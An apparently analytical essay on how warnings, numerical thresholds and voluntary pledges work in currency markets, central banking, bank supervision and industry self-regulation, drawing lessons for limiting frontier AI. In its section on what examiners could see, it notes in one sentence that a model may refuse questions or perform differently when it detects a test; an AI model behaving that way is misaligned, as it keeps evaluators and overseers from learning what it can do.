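Japan seems to have wanted to surprise traders. It had usually bought yen after a central bank decision or major economic data, but on 30 July it acted a day before the Bank of Japan's decision. Traders also thought Japan had bought yen on two days until the November figures showed three, as The Business Times' *Japan says three-day intervention lifted yen in summer* reports.

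By 3 August, the dollar had fallen by almost 9 yen, or a little under 0.6 yen for every trillion yen spent. An older study of the yen market, *Characteristic market behaviors caused by intervention in a foreign exchange market*, estimated about one yen per trillion. The comparison is rough, since the United States was also buying yen and the Bank of Japan's decision came in the same week, but it suggests that moving the yen has become more expensive.

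### Did words work better after the money?

Both governments repeatedly warned speculators after the joint purchase, and Donald Trump and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, expressed concern about the weak yen at their September summit. The yen still weakened from about 152 per dollar in early September to 158 in early November. It should have kept more of its gains if traders had found these warnings much more credible than before.

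The clearest test came on 12 November, when Atsushi Mimura, Japan's top currency official, said it was "too early" to forget what had happened in the summer, as The Straits Times' *Japan top currency diplomat says yen’s recent fall ‘too rapid’* (2026) reports. He was reminding traders that the government had carried out a threat less than four months before. After his remarks, the dollar was still at about 159.5 yen, up from 158.9 the previous afternoon, and it passed 160 in New York that night. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, then promised to take necessary action and work closely with the United States, according to Xinhua's *Japan's finance minister warns of action to stem yen slide if necessary* (2026). Three weeks later, the yen was weaker than 160 to the dollar and the government had not bought yen again.

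These warnings may still have slowed the fall. They came just after high American inflation figures, which strengthened the dollar against most currencies. By early December, the yen had done better over the previous month than the currencies of the other large advanced economies, and hedge funds had cut their net bets against it by more than half in one week in November. Fear of another official purchase of yen would explain both facts, but so would the interest-rate rise that many traders expected from the Bank of Japan later in December. The yen's path therefore gives little reason to think that buying yen made later warnings much more effective.

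One reason may be that buying yen shows a government is willing to act but uses up its reserves. Japan's foreign-currency reserves fell from $1.09 trillion at the end of July to $985 billion at the end of October. JPMorgan cited this decline when it judged another purchase unlikely while the dollar stayed in the low 160s against the yen. Others think traders underestimate Japan, which still has large reserves and can borrow dollars from the US Federal Reserve against its American government bonds. A purchase can also fail, and Sean Callow, an analyst at ITC Markets, warned that the resulting damage to a government's credibility can be "long lasting".

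### How AI differs

Everyone in the currency market can see the exchange rate, even if only the ministry knows the rate at which it would intervene. Officials and traders find out within minutes whether a remark has worked. With AI, outsiders often cannot see how capable an unreleased model is, let alone how close it is to a threshold. A developer may respond to a warning by not starting a training run, and the public may learn of this months later or never. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. They can compare the New Zealand dollar with a basket of currencies that move with it, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they hear the same warnings.

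Japan's finance ministry can issue a warning in the morning and spend trillions of yen intervening in the market that afternoon, without proving in court that a trader broke a rule. Few people who warn AI developers can do anything comparable. The closest parallel is the suspension of Fable 5, which the US government imposed within a day, though it had not announced a threat beforehand.

Traders can also comply more easily than AI developers. They can close a bet in seconds and reopen it the next morning, while a developer that stops a training run can fall weeks behind its rivals. If warnings with no action behind them barely move traders, there is little reason to expect them to have more effect on developers, who give up much more by complying. But officials can embarrass a frontier developer by name, which they can't do to traders, who are numerous and mostly anonymous. The developer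 also has a public record, employees who may object, and regulators it will have to deal with again.

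## Interest-rate promises with and without a number

Studies of currency warnings cannot show whether a number would have helped, because officials so rarely name an exchange rate. Promises about interest rates allow a better comparison. Some central banks have tied theirs to a date or an unemployment figure, others have used only words, and economists have measured how markets responded.

### How New Zealand moved rates by talking

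A central bank can steer interest rates by changing the amount of cash that commercial banks hold to settle payments with each other. If it removes cash, banks compete for what is left and overnight loans become more expensive. According to *Open mouth operations* (Guthrie and Wright, 2000), New Zealand's central bank rarely used this method between January 1989 and September 1997. Instead, it kept its target for settlement cash almost constant and made statements about the path it wanted short-term rates to follow.

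Rates on short and long loans immediately jumped in the direction the bank wanted. Guthrie and Wright used daily data on unexpected payments between the government and the private sector, which change the amount of cash in the system, to allow for the effect of cash on rates. They found that the bank's market operations did not explain the jumps.

They attribute the effect to an implied threat. Suppose overnight loans cost 7% and the central bank says it wants 8%. A lender that expects the bank to remove cash until the rate reaches 8% has no reason to lend for three months at 7%, because lending overnight and renewing would earn it more, by about 0.25% of the loan. Lenders therefore raise their three-month rates immediately, and the central bank never has to remove any cash.

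The same central bank's routine complaint about the exchange rate in 2014 had no measurable effect. The bank's threat over interest rates was probably more credible, because it controlled the supply of settlement cash and could change it within a day. A 1989 law also required it to keep prices stable, so lenders had reason to think the bank would act if they ignored it.

### "Whatever it takes"

In the summer of 2012, investors doubted that the euro would survive. They demanded high yields on Italian and Spanish government bonds (a bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price). High yields make borrowing more expensive for a government, which gives investors more reason to worry about its debts.

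On 26 July 2012, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told a London conference that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within its mandate. He did not mention an amount of money or a yield at which the ECB would act. But he also argued that governments' borrowing costs came within the mandate if they interfered with monetary policy (Draghi (2012), *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). Investors could take that as a hint that the ECB might buy government bonds.

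The ECB published its terms on 6 September 2012 in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions*. The terms were fairly exact about which countries and bonds qualified. A country had to join a European rescue programme and meet its conditions, and purchases would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run. But the ECB set no limit on the amount in advance and would decide "in full discretion" when to start and stop.

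No country had applied by August 2014, and the ECB had bought nothing under the programme. In *The financial and macroeconomic effects of OMT announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014) estimated the effect of the announcements alone. They measured the change in yields on the day of Draghi's speech, on the days of two further announcements in August and September 2012, and on the day after each, allowing for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. Two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points in Italy and Spain, which would save a government €2 billion a year on every €100 billion it borrowed. Ten-year yields fell by about 1 point, while German and French yields hardly moved. The effect persisted when they followed yields for up to five days.

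The fall was largest for the kind of bonds the ECB said it would buy, which suggests that investors responded to the programme's details as well as to the general reassurance. The estimate combines all three announcements, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to Draghi's famous phrase.

Accounts differ on how much of a plan existed in July. Timothy Geithner, then the US Treasury secretary, later said in an interview quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* that Draghi had improvised and "had no plan". Draghi told Barber and Jones (2019), in *Interview in the Financial Times*, that he had consulted others and thought deeply about the message, and that the ECB had already prepared several possible actions. He also said that, after the ECB's experience with an earlier bond-buying programme, the new commitment "needed to be clearly spelled out". Although vague words could start the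 recovery, Draghi did not think they could sustain it for long without a programme.

A number might have weakened the pledge. If the ECB had announced a limit of €200 billion, investors could have compared it with Italy's and Spain's debts and bet that the money would run out. The ECB could credibly leave the amount open because it issues the euros it would spend, whereas Japan needs foreign reserves to support the yen. Yields were also an unusually favourable target because fear had helped drive them up, so once the fear subsided, the ECB had less reason to buy bonds.

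### Dates, conditions and plain words

After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks cut their interest rates almost as far as they could. To lower longer-term rates too, they began telling the public how long they expected to keep their own rates low, a practice called forward guidance. *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared different forms of this guidance.

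Ehrmann and colleagues tested interest-rate promises by measuring how two-year bond yields responded to surprises in economic news. An unexpectedly strong jobs report normally raises these yields because investors expect the central bank to raise rates sooner. If investors firmly believe that rates will stay low for two years, the report should barely move yields. The researchers measured yields from an hour before to an hour after almost 5,000 news releases in seven countries, all at times when the central bank's rate was 1% or lower. They also measured how much professional forecasters disagreed about short-term rates three months ahead, using the gap between high and low forecasts.

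| Type of guidance | Example | Rise in yields after good news of typical size (hundredths of a percentage point) | Gap between forecasters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Open-ended wording | ECB from 2013: low rates "for an extended period of time" | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Date up to 18 months away | Bank of Canada in April 2009: until mid-2010 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Date more than 18 months away | US Federal Reserve in August 2011: at least until mid-2013 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
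| Condition in the economy | US Federal Reserve in December 2012: while unemployment is above 6.5% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Open-ended promises made no clear difference to the reaction to news or to disagreement among forecasters. Promises tied to a distant date or to economic conditions cut the reaction by about three-quarters and also reduced disagreement. Promises tied to a nearby date more than doubled the reaction. They may have reduced disagreement, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

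A nearby date is as exact as a distant one, so precision alone does not explain these results. Ehrmann and colleagues offer a model in which traders learn from market prices. Each trader knows something about the economy that the others don't, and prices combine what they know. When a central bank gives a date, traders rely less on their own information, so prices reflect less of it. Traders may then put more weight on public news.

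In the model, the central bank sets its rate at *θ* = *απ*, where *π* is how far the economy departs from expectations and *α* is how strongly the bank responds. Guidance lowers *α*. With the values in the paper's charts, lowering *α* from 3.4 to 2.2 increases the reaction of bond prices to news from 0.34 to 0.79. The reaction does not return to 0.34 until *α* falls to about 0.8. A weak promise can therefore make bond prices more sensitive to news than no promise would.

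The economist Jeffrey Campbell urges caution about the finding on nearby dates in his *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"* (2019). The effect of the wording is also hard to separate from the effect of the country, because most of the data on distant dates come from the United States, and only Japan, Britain and the United States tied their guidance to economic conditions. Guidance counts as tied to economic conditions whether or not the condition contains a number.

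Action by a central bank seems to make up for weak wording in its guidance. In a shorter article, *How to signal the future path of interest rates?* (2019), the same researchers report that every type of guidance reduced uncertainty when the central bank was also buying bonds or reinvesting the proceeds of earlier purchases.

In a survey that Ehrmann and colleagues cite, academics preferred guidance tied to economic conditions by a large margin, while the heads of central banks preferred open-ended wording. Open-ended guidance had the least effect on markets, but central bankers may prefer it because they are held to what they promise.

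### Two unemployment thresholds

On 12 December 2012, the US Federal Reserve (Fed) replaced its guidance that interest rates would stay near zero until mid-2015 with a set of economic thresholds. Steven Beckner, a journalist, called the change "a major departure". The Fed now expected to keep rates near zero "at least as long as" unemployment was above 6.5%, its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and the public's long-term inflation expectations were stable. It considered the thresholds consistent with its previous date, according to Treasury & Risk's *Fed to Expand Asset Purchases Next Year* (2012). The MReport noted that the Fed did not project the economy to reach them until 2015.

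The Bank of England followed in August 2013, saying it intended not to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and reaching the threshold would take about 750,000 more jobs, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, said it had chosen unemployment partly because measures of it were "reliable and well understood".

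Carney also argued that the threshold would work despite the Bank's uncertainty about productivity, the amount each worker produces. If productivity recovered, firms could produce more without hiring many people, so unemployment would fall slowly and the Bank would keep rates low for longer.

The Bank listed three "knockouts", conditions that would cancel the guidance, in its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013). One was a forecast that inflation would probably be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months. The other two, which had no number, would apply if the public's inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored" or if low rates posed a "significant threat" to financial stability. *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) states that there would be "no presumption" of an immediate rate increase if a knockout occurred.

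Unemployment fell much faster than expected in both countries. On 12 February 2014, when British unemployment was close to 7%, the Bank of England replaced its six-month-old threshold with open-ended guidance. The Fed did the same on 19 March. American unemployment dropped below 6.5% that year, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, which was closer to the date it had abandoned than to when unemployment crossed the threshold.

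Neither bank broke its promise. The phrase "at least as long as" rules out an early increase but doesn't require one afterwards, and Economics Online's *Forward guidance* recounts that the Bank of England had insisted 7% was a threshold, not a "trigger". Each bank gave an exact number but left open what it would do when unemployment reached it. Many people had still expected something to happen at that point. Ehrmann and colleagues write that the public widely thought the Fed had to deviate from its message because the message had proved too simple.

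The unemployment rate can be a poor guide to the strength of an economy because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 70 people in a workforce of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 7%. If ten of them stop looking, it falls to 6.1%, although nobody has found a job. The right threshold was also uncertain. According to Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision*, 7% was about half a percentage point above the Bank's estimate of equilibrium unemployment, roughly the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. If the true equilibrium rate was lower than the Bank thought, unemployment could reach 7% while the economy still needed low interest rates.

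Abandoning the thresholds embarrassed both banks and left them with open-ended wording, which had no clear effect in the cross-country study. Keeping them would also have achieved little, since they no longer indicated when rates would rise. While unemployment was well above the threshold, investors could ignore most economic news. As it approached the threshold, the promise covered a shorter and shorter period.

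### What this means for a limit on AI

The New Zealand central bank and the ECB didn't need to state a number because investors believed both banks were able and willing to act. An AI regulator with a similar reputation could probably leave a term like "unacceptable risk" undefined and still make developers cautious. It would first have to earn that reputation, and the ECB's experience suggests that it should publish a procedure soon after its first warning.

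A developer's safety framework is more like forward guidance, because it describes the developer's own future conduct. Outsiders learn about as much from a promise to pause "as appropriate" as investors did from "an extended period". They could learn more from a numerical threshold, but the measure may stop tracking the danger, as perplexity would have done when reasoning models arrived. The developer then has to act on a threshold it no longer believes in or abandon it just as it starts to matter.

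Outsiders could check the central banks' reasons for abandoning their thresholds, because figures on jobs, wages and inflation are public. An AI developer's claim that it dropped a threshold because of a bad test would be easier to judge if the developer had said in advance what would invalidate the number and let an outside evaluator decide whether that had happened. The Bank of England set some conditions of this kind, called knockouts, but they covered inflation and financial stability, and the threshold failed because unemployment fell too fast.

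## The six-times-earnings warning to American banks

The unemployment thresholds of the Fed and the Bank of England described what the central banks themselves would do. In March 2013, American regulators published a threshold for lending by the banks they supervise, which is closer to a government limit on AI developers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) were worried about leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. Their *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) states that total debt above six times a company's yearly earnings "raises concerns for most industries".

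That sentence did not ban such loans or mean that a loan below six times earnings was safe. The agencies noted that they were not adopting the guidance as a rule. When commenters on the draft complained about "bright line" tests, the agencies agreed that acceptable debt levels vary between industries and that banks should do their own analysis.

### How to calculate the ratio

The guidance measures earnings as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a rough estimate of the cash a business generates before it pays its lenders. A company with $650 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA has a debt-to-earnings ratio of 6.5.

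The number six is exact, but banks have some freedom in calculating the ratio. Under the guidance, they count debt after planned asset sales. If the company plans to sell unused land for $80 million and repay debt with the money, its ratio falls to 5.7. If it instead raises the $80 million by selling a division that produces $10 million of its EBITDA, the ratio falls only to 6.3. Adding $10 million in expected annual savings from a merger to EBITDA would lower the original ratio to 5.9. The agencies told banks to watch for overly optimistic forecasts of this kind, but left them to judge which were realistic.

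The guidance also describes a test of whether a company can repay its debt. Supervisors commonly took it as good evidence if the company could repay at least half of its total debt within five to seven years. Suppose that a company has a steady EBITDA of $100 million, pays 7% interest, spends $25 million a year on taxes and investment, and uses everything left to repay debt:

| Debt as a multiple of EBITDA | Debt at the start | Share repaid after seven years |
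|---|---|---|
| 4 | $400 million | 100% |
| 5 | $500 million | 69% |
| 6 | $600 million | 48% |
| 7 | $700 million | 32% |

In this example, the company fails the repayment test at about six times earnings. But at 5% interest, the company with $600 million of debt would repay 61% of it and pass. A ban on every loan above six times earnings would therefore block some loans that borrowers could repay, which is a reasonable argument for writing "raises concerns" instead.

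### What a bank risked by ignoring the warning

Bank examiners could give a poor rating to a loan that did not meet the guidance. The bank itself could then face criticism or a lower rating for unsafe practices, according to *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. This applied even if the bank intended to sell the loan to investors. Banks often arrange leveraged loans for a fee and then sell them, so they could otherwise have argued that they no longer bore the risk.

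The agencies also made violations easier to find. They expected banks to give their managers detailed reports at least every quarter, which could include how often the bank had made exceptions to its own lending policies. They estimated that a typical bank supervised by the OCC would need about 1,350 hours of work to set up what the guidance required and 1,700 hours a year afterwards. The Federal Reserve addressed its covering letter, *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), to both the banks and the officials who supervised them.

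It is less certain how strictly examiners enforced the guidance. White & Case cites reports that examiners told banks to treat it as binding and issued formal warnings for failing to follow it. A congressman raised these reports at a hearing in 2018. If they are accurate, banks faced a stricter policy than the published one.

### Twenty months before banks responded

The agencies gave banks until 21 May 2013 to comply. On 7 November 2014, almost 20 months after publishing the guidance, they issued a list of frequently asked questions (FAQs) to explain how they were applying it. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, examined how lending changed after each document. They found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies issued the FAQs. They found no comparable response before then, although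 banks had already had the number and a compliance date for more than a year.

Other economists in the Federal Reserve System found a similar result when they looked at new term loans to companies with weak credit ratings. A term loan is paid out as a lump sum and repaid over a set period. The share of these loans at regulated banks fell notably, but only after the FAQs. The share could have fallen because banks lent less or because other lenders lent more, so this finding alone does not show how much lending banks gave up. The same researchers found that banks reacted to the Fed's 2011 stress tests, which checked whether banks had enough capital to survive a severe recession. The tested banks approved fewer applications for very large mortgages, and those with weaker capital cut back more. Unlike the guidance, those tests produced a result for each bank, and the Fed could block a bank's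 dividend plans.

The FAQs succeeded where the original guidance had not. The simplest explanation is that banks had not understood what the agencies wanted until the FAQs put it more clearly. Hogan Lovells (2015), another law firm, describes the FAQs as an attempt to "further clarify and reiterate" expectations.

But not everyone accepts that the FAQs only clarified the guidance. In a discussion published by SFNet, a trade association for secured lenders, one speaker said some of the "most biting pieces" of the policy were in the FAQs, and that the agencies had never asked the industry to comment on them. Another said regulators allowed very few exceptions. The rules around the sentence about six times earnings may have become much stricter, even though the sentence itself didn't change.

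A third possible explanation is that banks stopped making these loans because the FAQs convinced them that examiners would penalize them for it, even though the threshold was still six times earnings. Currency traders similarly close their bets when a warning makes intervention seem more likely. A bank whose examiners visit less often would have had less reason to expect a penalty.

The difference between banks favours this last explanation. Every supervised bank could read the FAQs, so if better wording or stricter text had been enough, less closely supervised banks should have responded too. The comparison isn't perfect, because large banks make most leveraged loans and had more of this lending to cut. According to the Fed's letter, the agencies also released the FAQs with the results of a 2014 review of large loans shared by several lenders, so the effect of the clarification is difficult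 to separate from that of the inspection.

Still, the case comes unusually close to showing what happens when enforcement changes but the threshold stays the same. The stated number had little effect until banks believed that examiners would act on it, and the most closely supervised banks responded most.

### The loans moved to other lenders

Companies that could not borrow from a bank could turn to nonbanks, lenders such as private credit funds that do not take deposits and face much lighter regulation. Kim and colleagues found that the guidance caused leveraged lending to move to nonbanks. They also found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending. They did not find that nonbanks had looser lending policies than banks.

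If nonbanks did use the money that way, some of the risk returned to the banks, though in a safer form. Suppose a fund lends a company $100 million, using $60 million borrowed from a bank and $40 million from its own investors. If the company repays only $70 million, the investors lose $30 million and the bank gets all its money back. If the company repays $50 million, the investors lose all $40 million and the bank loses $10 million. The bank would have lost $50 million if it had made the whole loan itself. However, its examiners may know less about the company than if the bank had lent to it directly.

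The guidance therefore seems to have protected individual banks better than it protected the financial system. The agencies had wanted to protect both, since they warned in 2013 that poorly made loans could create risks for the whole system after banks sold them. If risky lending falls by $10 billion at supervised banks and rises by $8 billion elsewhere, a study of the banks alone will greatly overstate how much of it the threshold prevented.

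Officials have drawn different conclusions from the growth of nonbank lending. According to Banking Dive, a trade news site, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees the trillion-dollar private credit market as a sign that regulation has overburdened banks. Martin Gruenberg, a former chair of the FDIC, has pointed out that some nonbanks are heavily in debt and closely tied to the banking system. Both could be right, because a rule can be too strict for the firms it covers while leaving out others that also pose a risk.

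A limit on AI could have the same weakness if it restrains only the developers that officials watch most closely. A customer that cannot get a capability from one company may get it from a smaller one or download an open model, which Washington's voluntary framework does not cover. A cloud company could also hold back its own models while renting computing power to a developer that releases similar ones. However, business would probably shift to other developers more slowly than lending shifts to other lenders, because a fund needs mainly money and some analysts to replace a bank, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. That gives regulators more time to extend a limit to other developers, at least until training costs fall.

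### How the warning lost its force

The agencies had avoided the formal rulemaking procedure, which later became a legal problem. Under the Congressional Review Act, federal agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them through a fast procedure. In October 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the leveraged lending guidance counted as a rule under this law. The agencies had never submitted it and did not do so afterwards. White & Case describes the guidance as in "regulatory limbo" from then on.

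In February 2018, Fed chair Jerome Powell stressed to Congress that the guidance did not bind banks. Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, told a finance industry group that banks could make leveraged loans if they had enough capital, managed the business properly and stayed safe. According to the headline of a news report on his speech, he expected leverage to increase.

In September the agencies then issued a general statement, promising not to take enforcement action on the basis of guidance and saying that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" it. They also intended to use fewer numerical thresholds and to treat any that remained as examples. In 2021, after a petition from two banking associations, they made these principles binding on themselves through formal rules.

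The legal status of the six-times threshold had changed little, since the 2013 document had already stated that it was not a rule. But bankers had reason to think that examiners would now be more lenient about loans above six times earnings. If banks then made many more of these loans, that would be consistent with supervisory pressure having held them back, but would not prove it, because low interest rates and strong investor demand also encourage companies to borrow more.

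On 5 December 2025, the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance and the FAQs. They called the documents "overly restrictive" and said the guidance had applied to loans it was not meant to cover, including some to financially strong companies. They also cited the failure to submit the guidance to Congress and the large share of the market that banks had lost to nonbanks.

Kim and colleagues provide some support for the market-share argument, but it probably explains only part of the growth in private credit. Regulators had been telling banks for more than seven years before the withdrawal that guidance was not binding. Growth after 2018 is therefore harder to attribute to the six-times warning than growth in the first years after the FAQs, unless banks kept following the warning out of habit or fear that a later administration would enforce it again.

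In December 2025, the OCC and FDIC withdrew the guidance and replaced it with eight general principles. These contain no debt ratio, and each bank now decides what counts as a leveraged loan, though examiners will still review the loans. The Fed did not join the withdrawal. White & Case noted reports that it was likely to follow, but in July 2026 the Fed's online copy of its guidance letter still carried no withdrawal notice.

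The number may have made the guidance easier to attack, because "six times" looks more like a limit than an instruction to lend prudently does. Banks treated some of the tests as bright lines despite the agencies' assurances. A regulator can act sooner by using a nonbinding number instead of going through a slow rule-making process, but a court or legislature may later treat the number as a rule. Whether a number is in effect a rule could also become a question for a voluntary AI threshold if developers come to regard it as compulsory.

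### What examiners could see

Examiners work on the premises of large American banks for much of the year. They can ask for a loan file, recalculate the borrower's ratio and question the forecast behind it. They also have power over the bank because their findings affect its rating. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are the nearest equivalent, but they reportedly have less access than the companies promised and cannot penalise anyone. The European AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, but it does not base inspectors at each developer.

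Examiners also had an easier measurement to make than AI evaluators do. A borrower's debt and past earnings are in its accounts, although people can argue about which savings belong in EBITDA. An AI evaluator has to find out what a model can do, and the model may refuse questions or perform differently when it detects a test.

Banks make many leveraged loans, so an examiner could criticise one without stopping the bank's business, and the bank could learn from the criticism before making the next loan. A frontier developer trains only a few major models, so an official who objects to one may be holding up the company's main product. This gives the developer more reason to fight the decision, and the official has fewer chances to build a reputation through small decisions.

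## Threatened laws, voluntary pledges and inspections

Bank examiners already had power over the banks when the agencies warned about leveraged loans, but legislators who threaten an industry with a new law have no such power until they pass it, and often they never do. AI developers faced this kind of threat for much of 2026, with several bills in Congress and no federal limit in force. Economists have studied two American cases in which politicians threatened to control an industry's prices but did not: credit cards in 1991 and prescription drugs in 1993.

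### The Senate's vote on credit card rates

On 11 November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said at a dinner that he would like credit card rates to come down. Two days later, the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest card issuers charged 19.8%. The banks lobbied hard, the White House retracted Bush's remark, and within about a week the House looked unlikely to agree. Members of Congress still proposed reviewing card rates again in 12 or 18 months. Issuers therefore knew what cap the Senate wanted, but not how far they had to cut rates before Congress would drop the issue. By late April 1992, the press considered the risk of a cap small.

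Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, explains why the threat of regulation can lower prices. A firm's value is an average of its profits with and without regulation, weighted by how likely regulation is. Suppose a card issuer would earn $100 million without a cap on interest rates and $60 million with one, and the chance of a cap is 30%. It can expect $88 million. If it gives up $5 million of its uncapped profit by cutting rates, and this lowers the chance of a cap to 10%, it can expect $91.5 million. But if Congress will decide without looking at rates, the issuer can expect only $84.5 million after the cut. It therefore has a reason to cut only if its own rates affect what Congress does. If the cut does lower the risk, a rival with the same profits that leaves its rates alone can expect $96 million, because it benefits from the lower risk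 without giving up any profit.

Politicians talked almost exclusively about the largest issuers, so those companies had the most influence over whether a cap passed. Stango compared the 20 largest with smaller ones, using data on nearly 200 issuers. Around the time of the threat, the largest may have cut their rates by over a percentage point more than the others. Of the 18 cuts the largest issuers announced between 1986 and 1996, 11 came in the year after Bush's remark. Citibank cut its rate from 19.8% to 15.8% for some customers, and Chemical Bank from 19.8% to 17.8% for all of them. The lowest new rate any of the largest issuers announced during the threat was 14.4%, just above the Senate's cap.

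The national average rate fell too. Stango estimated how much of the fall was unusual, using three methods that treat market interest rates differently:

| Time since the threat began | Unusual fall in the average card rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Two years | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Three years | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Four years | 2.2 to 2.5 |

About three-quarters of the four-year fall came after the first year, by which time Congress had turned to other matters. Stango suggests that issuers still feared a cap. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering one, shares in three credit card specialists fell by an average of 11% in a day, then recovered once the White House denied it. But Stango does not attribute the whole fall to the threat, and competition could also explain the later cuts. AT&T had entered the market aggressively and had lowered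 its rate twice in 1991 before Bush spoke. Issuers were also getting better at identifying reliable customers and offering them cheaper credit.

Share prices provide a cleaner test, although Stango could examine only three rate cuts announced during the threat. In normal times, a rate cut had no clear effect on the announcing company's shares. In the five trading days after a cut announced during the threat, those shares rose about 11% more than the market's movements would predict, and rivals' shares rose 4 to 5% more. Investors would be unlikely to welcome a competitor's rate cut unless they thought it made a cap less likely.

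### Drug companies settle on 4.2%

The threat to drug companies lasted longer and was less specific. In January 1993, Hillary Clinton took charge of a White House task force on health care reform, and leaks that spring suggested the reform would control drug prices. The plan published in September contained no price controls, and Congress shelved the reform a year later. Investors had taken the threat seriously. *Gradual Incorporation of Information* (Ellison and Mullin, 2001) found that drug companies' shares fell by 52.3% relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993.

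In 1990, the drug company Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation, and at first no other major company joined it. By March 1993, nine companies had made this pledge, and another twelve followed that year. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce the pledges, with independent audits and a policy for companies that broke them. The department refused on 1 October.

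Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, found that the companies coordinated anyway, based on the list prices of 106 leading prescription drugs. In the six months to October 1993, companies changed 162 of these prices (each for one strength and package size of a drug), and 82 of the changes were increases of about 4.2%. No other six-month period between 1989 and 1996 had such a dense cluster. Yet consumer prices had not risen by more than 4% a year since July 1991. The pledge to follow "inflation" had left the companies free to choose the index, and 4.2% matched the previous year's rise in producer prices for drugs, so they may have measured their restraint against their own earlier increases.

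Companies that sold more drugs for the elderly were more likely to choose 4.2%, although the statistical evidence for this is modest. They had more to fear from price controls, because the government could have imposed them through Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. Companies with long patents also had a lot of future profit to protect. They were no more likely to choose 4.2%, but they increased their political donations more than other companies did. In an earlier version of the research, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, Ellison and Wolfram found that companies with longer patents and growing donations slowed their price rises more than competitors in 1992 and 1994.

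List prices are public, but hospitals and pharmacies negotiate discounts from them. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on what buyers actually paid for antibiotics, which showed much weaker signs of coordination. The companies may have cared mainly about appearances, or they may have meant to hold down all their prices but found this difficult with so many products and buyers.

The restraint seems to have continued after the threat ended. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most exposed companies later raised prices faster to make up for it. Drug prices rose almost exactly in line with general inflation from 1993 to 1996, according to The Incidental Economist's *Even the consideration of drug price controls reduces prices*. They had previously risen about three times as fast, according to another post on the site. Other changes in the industry could have contributed to the slowdown.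 Companies' research spending also grew more slowly than their sales for a time, so the restraint may have led to fewer new drugs for patients.

These companies changed card rates and list prices, which were public, so politicians could see the changes. An AI developer under a similar threat has much more reason to change what Congress can see, such as a release date or which customers get access, than to change how it uses a model internally.

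### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's pledge was harder to check than a pledge about prices. The industry's reputation had suffered badly in the 1980s, above all from the accident in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. One code calls for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but leaves each company to decide how much, so a company could comply by slightly reducing any kind of waste, including office paper.

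Members graded their own progress each year and reported it to the association, and no outsider had to check the reports. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for doing so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions data that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, they added up releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

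Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. But none of the tests showed that members improved faster.

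The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could have pointed to real reductions, and only the comparison with other companies suggests Responsible Care did not cause them. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to non-members. If so, membership partly shielded companies from the pressure that made others improve.

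Self-regulation seems to have worked better in the nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed it. The industry's safety institute twice passed its findings about a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the chemical industry as replying to the research that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

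AI developers' safety frameworks resemble the original Responsible Care because developers set their own thresholds and mostly judge their own results. Researchers would struggle to repeat King and Lenox's test on these frameworks. Dangerous capabilities have no common record like the one for emissions, and most leading developers have published a framework, which leaves few without one for comparison.

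### When companies keep their promises

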